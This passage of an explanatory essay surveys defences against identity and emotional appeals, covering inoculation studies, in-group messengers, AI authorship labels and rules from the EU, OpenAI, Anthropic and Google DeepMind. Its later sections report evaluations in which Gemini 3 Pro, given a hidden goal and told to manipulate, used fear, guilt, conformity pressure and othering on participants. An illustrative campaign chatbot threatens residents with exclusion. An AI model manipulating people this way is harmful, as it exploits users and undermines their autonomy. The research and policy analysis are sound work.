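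No experiment has tested the whole argument. Researchers could build a forum, recruit volunteers for several months and randomly vary the share of false members. But if they warn the volunteers that some members may be machines, the volunteers will have less reason to believe the crowd is real. If they don't warn them, they face the same objections as the Zurich team.

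## What works against an appeal that facts do not answer?

The engineer's survey can show that the flood wall is sound, but it doesn't counter the appeal "be one of us and vote yes". To weaken that appeal, someone could warn voters about the tactic, find a messenger they see as one of their own, help them feel less threatened, or tell them that an AI wrote the leaflet. Governments and AI companies have also written rules about how models may influence people.

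### Warning people about the technique

*Inoculation*, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s, applies the idea of a vaccine to persuasion. People get a warning that someone will try to manipulate them, then see a weak example and an explanation of what is wrong with it. Early versions prepared people for one argument, but newer ones teach them to recognise a technique, so inoculation could in principle work against messages that make no checkable claim.

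Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five videos of about 90 seconds each (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Each video used harmless, funny examples to cover one technique: emotional language, scapegoating, personal attacks, false dichotomies or incoherent arguments. In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts. Some posts used the technique under study, and the others were neutral versions of similar content.

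Every video helped people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, with effects ranging from *d* = 0.28 for scapegoating to 0.68 for false dichotomies. The emotional language video had an effect of 0.49 on recognition and smaller effects on which posts people trusted (0.25) and were willing to share (0.21). The scapegoating video had no significant effect on trust or sharing, perhaps because people were already fairly good at spotting scapegoating. This is discouraging for efforts to counter appeals to group identity, because scapegoating was the only one of the five techniques that involves an out-group, and no video dealt with offers of belonging.

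The team then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, some viewers answered one question about which technique a headline used, and the researchers compared their answers with those of similar users who had not seen a video. Across 22,632 answers, the videos improved recognition by *h* = 0.09, where *h* measures the difference between two proportions. If half the comparison group answered correctly, this would mean four or five more correct answers per hundred people. The effect was just below 0.10, the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would matter. For the emotional language video alone, it was 0.05.

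#### From recognising a tactic to resisting it

People scrolling a social media feed aren't prompted to look for a technique, as they are in a quiz. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed people the emotional language video partway through a simulated feed. In four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the rest of the feed contained only test posts about emotional language (*d* = 0.16). The effect disappeared when the researchers added posts that used other manipulation techniques or filled the feed with real tweets.

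An earlier British experiment had a more encouraging result. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, put real misinformation posts on a simulated platform and found that inoculation reduced engagement with them more than "false" tags did. This doesn't directly contradict Wang's study, which used a different treatment and different posts. Many of Wang's real tweets were merely emotional, not misinformation, and people may have had no reason to avoid those.

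The most realistic test, on Twitter, was inconclusive. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted advertisements at a list of 967,640 accounts and found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the first of their two studies, about 0.47 per cent of tweets with links led to unreliable sites, both in the group targeted with the inoculation video and in the control group. However, only about 7.5 per cent of the people on the list could have seen the video aimed at them, so a 10 per cent cut in such links among the inoculation video's viewers would have lowered the group's total by less than 1 per cent.

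The same paper cites evidence that this video's effect on recognition fades within 48 hours. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports that reminders can make inoculation last longer. A campaign would still have to get people to watch the reminders.

#### Does inoculation make people distrust everything?

If people rate manipulative posts as more manipulative after watching a video, they may have learned to recognise the technique, or they may just have become more suspicious. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on two inoculation games and concluded that players had become more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

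The video experiments partly avoid this problem by measuring the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. Suppose the average manipulativeness rating rises from 4 to 5 for manipulative posts and from 2 to 3 for neutral ones. The gap is still 2, so the measure would correctly show no improvement. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) combined 33 inoculation experiments and found that people became better at discriminating, without a general rise in suspicion. On that evidence, the objection applies to some treatments but not to inoculation as a whole.

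The problem is harder with identity appeals, because the same words can be honest or manipulative. A resident who learned to distrust every message about neighbours would also distrust a true warning that her neighbours will be flooded. To detect this distrust of true warnings, a test must compare a manipulative post with an honest one that is just as emotional, rather than with a bland one.

### A reply from someone on the same side

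People may accept a correction more easily from a member of their own group. Adam Berinsky (2017) tested corrections of the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. A rebuttal from a Republican politician worked best, including among Democrats. Surprise, unlike group loyalty, can explain the effect on Democrats, because a Republican had nothing to gain from defending Obama's reform. Swire and colleagues found that the source's party made relatively little difference to corrections of Trump's statements, so the advantage is not reliable.

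A member of the group can also object to an appeal that contains no fact. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2002) found that Australians were less defensive about criticism of Australians when it came from another Australian. In a field experiment, Kevin Munger (2017) used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke white men who had used a racist slur against others. The message, that the target was a real person who would be hurt, appealed to feeling more than it corrected the men. They used the slur significantly less often afterwards if the account appeared to belong to a white man with many followers.

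For the flood wall, the equivalent of Munger's rebuke might be a well-known resident saying, "I've lived here for sixty years and I'm voting no. Nobody will think less of you for doing the same." In the earlier model of loyalty and accuracy, this lowers *b*, the reward for agreeing with the neighbours, whereas the engineer's survey changes only *p*. The resident's statement answers version B's identity appeal with another one, so it cannot be part of a campaign to get rid of such appeals. It also needs a resident willing to take a risk, because groups often judge a disloyal member more harshly than an outsider who says the same thing.

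### Making the evidence less threatening

*Self-affirmation* is meant to reduce the threat without changing the messenger. People spend a few minutes writing about a value that matters to them, such as friendship or creativity. In theory, this reminds them that they have other sources of self-respect, so they feel less need to defend themselves against unwelcome evidence. Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues (2000) found that people who had done such an exercise were more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment and abortion.

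Larger political tests of self-affirmation have mostly been disappointing. Nyhan and Reifler (2019) found that presenting evidence in graphs reduced misperceptions, but found little sign that self-affirmation did. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues (2022) combined studies by several independent research teams, which had used different self-affirmation exercises to try to change policy attitudes, factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and hostility between parties. The exercises consistently had little effect. Self-affirmation may help some people in some situations, but campaigners have no good reason to expect it to work on an electorate, and few voters would write an essay about their values before reading campaign material.

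### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested authorship labels on policy messages written by a language model. About 1,600 Americans read a message that was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved attitudes by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the AI label did not significantly reduce this effect.

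These messages were policy arguments, so the result doesn't show whether a label would make a false claim to be a neighbour less persuasive. A label still gives readers information they may want, even if it doesn't change their minds.

### Why a ban on the language would not work

The simplest rule would ban models from writing emotional or identity appeals. A classifier could enforce this fairly easily, but the ban would also cover honest speech, such as version C when the danger is real, or a no campaigner saying "you live here, so you will share the bill". Models would also have to refuse to write an evacuation notice that frightened people enough to leave.

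A rule could instead be based only on results, and forbid any message that changes people's minds by more than a certain amount. This would penalise version A if its cost figures were true and persuasive. It would also miss failed manipulation. Suppose a campaigner knows the wall is sound but has a model write to lonely newcomers, "Everyone will know how you voted, and nobody will speak to you again." The newcomers recognise the trick and throw the letters away. The letters change no one's mind, but the campaigner has still tried to frighten vulnerable people with a lie.

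As the section on judges explained, an appeal's wording, the intention behind it and what it makes people feel each need separate evidence. Harm also has to be measured, and the existing rules combine these four things in different ways.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act forbids AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system has the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, stresses that these conditions are cumulative, so a case fails if any one of them is not proved.

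A regulator may not have to prove intent, despite the word "purposefully" in the ban. Because an effect can take the place of an objective, the ban can apply "even when there is no intention of manipulation", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This matters for language models, which may learn a tactic from their training without anybody asking for it.

Suppose a campaign chatbot threatens residents with exclusion. To prove an effect, a regulator would need to show that the threat changed people's decisions, and one voter's history can't show what she would have done without it. A randomised comparison could measure the effect across many voters, but the company has the users and data needed to run one. Records of the chatbot's instructions might be easier to obtain and could show its objective.

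The harm requirement would probably be the bigger obstacle. One of the Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, gives the example of "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. A vote to repair a wall that is already sound might cost each household a small sum. Much political manipulation could therefore fall outside the ban, while a companion chatbot that drove someone to self-harm would be a far stronger case. *Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) analysed a draft of the Act and proposed definitions of the techniques it left undefined, along with revisions to strengthen its protection.

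### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, also limits how they may be used. The October 2025 version says OpenAI will not let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". An earlier version had a more specific rule: "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views." Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the rules that developers and users could not override. The rule allowed persuasive political content for a broad audience but not content that exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group.

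Under that distinction, a model could write version B for every household in town, but it should refuse to adapt the leaflet for people who had recently moved there and had no friends. The two leaflets could be nearly identical, so a judge could not find the breach from the text alone and would need to know who would receive the leaflet and why the campaign had chosen them.

*SpecEval* (2025) used models as judges to audit 16 models against their makers' published rules. GPT-4.1, an older model, followed OpenAI's rules 79 per cent of the time on average but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. The judge in that comparison was also an OpenAI model, so self-preference could have inflated the scores.

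OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for before releasing a model. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion and rated it by effect and potential harm. The highest level was a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its other rules. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it was reasonable to address the risk through the terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

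Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closest to providing a test for whether an appeal is justified. It lets Claude appeal to emotion or self-interest when this is "accurate and relevant", and rules out exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also counts Claude's reluctance to disclose how it is influencing someone as a warning sign. Version C would meet this standard if children really were at risk, but a false threat of exclusion would violate it even if nobody believed the threat.

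To check compliance, an auditor would need the transcript and the facts about the wall, but not a before-and-after survey. It is much harder to check whether Claude would be willing to disclose its method, because its account of its reasons may be wrong. These standards also apply mainly to Claude's attempts to influence the person it is talking to. If a campaigner asks it for a persuasive leaflet, the main question under the constitution is what harm the leaflet could do.

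### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a capability that people could misuse, and it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that extra harm "at severe scale" can reasonably be expected. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

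A model that reaches the threshold triggers further requirements, including a documented case, made before public release, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because it thinks society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. The mixed results for inoculation are a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

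These are the main things someone would have to show under each rule:

| Rule | Wording or technique | Intention | Effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | An objective can replace an effect | An effect can replace an objective | Significant, and actual or reasonably likely |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Content that manipulates | What the user wants it for, and whom it targets | Not required | Not required |
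| Anthropic's constitution | Inaccurate, irrelevant or exploitative appeals | Hidden influence is a warning sign | Not required | Matters mainly for content users request |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Manipulative capability | Not required | Large and systematic | Expected, at severe scale |

### Measuring manipulation and its effects together

The evaluation behind Google DeepMind's threshold is the most thorough that any developer has published. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive in another.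 A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

A model judge checked the policy conversations for eight tactics. Four relate to group identity or emotion: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, pressure to conform, and "othering and maligning", which means setting an in-group against an out-group and attributing bad qualities to the out-group. At least one of the eight tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal.

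The extra tactics made little difference to people's views on policy. Among participants who initially leaned the other way, about 49 per cent switched sides after talking to the version of the model with manipulative instructions and 46 per cent after talking to the other version, compared with 31 per cent of those who read the cards. The margin of error on the three-point gap is about six points, so a modest benefit from manipulation is possible. A test that measured only the effect on people's views would have rated the two versions about the same, although one used these tactics more than three times as often.

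The result did not hold for every topic. On supplements, 55 per cent of participants switched sides with the manipulative instructions, 41 per cent without them and 46 per cent after reading the cards. The researchers did not count tactics in those conversations, so they can't say which tactics might have mattered. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a developer can't assume that a model that passes in one country will pass in another.

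Akbulut and colleagues found that people changed their minds less often in policy conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those with othering. These correlations do not establish that othering works and fear doesn't, because the model may have tried fear on people who were already resisting, and the correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons.

The model judge added further uncertainty. It was correct on about 95 per cent of clear examples labelled by experts, but on only 57 per cent of difficult cases labelled by lay people. Experts who labelled a few of the difficult cases agreed with the judge slightly more often than expected by chance, and not at all with the lay people. The definitions make some of this uncertainty unavoidable. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so classifying "a child will drown" requires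 knowing the condition of the wall.

Evaluations without human participants are cheaper, but they can't measure whether manipulative tactics work on people and may misstate how often the tactics appear. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the rates of manipulative replies rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent. *CogManip* (2026) used an AI judge to score 13 newer models on 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored significantly higher than the rest. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite its strong general abilities, which suggests that a capable model need not be manipulative. These scores could help developers find models that use manipulative tactics.
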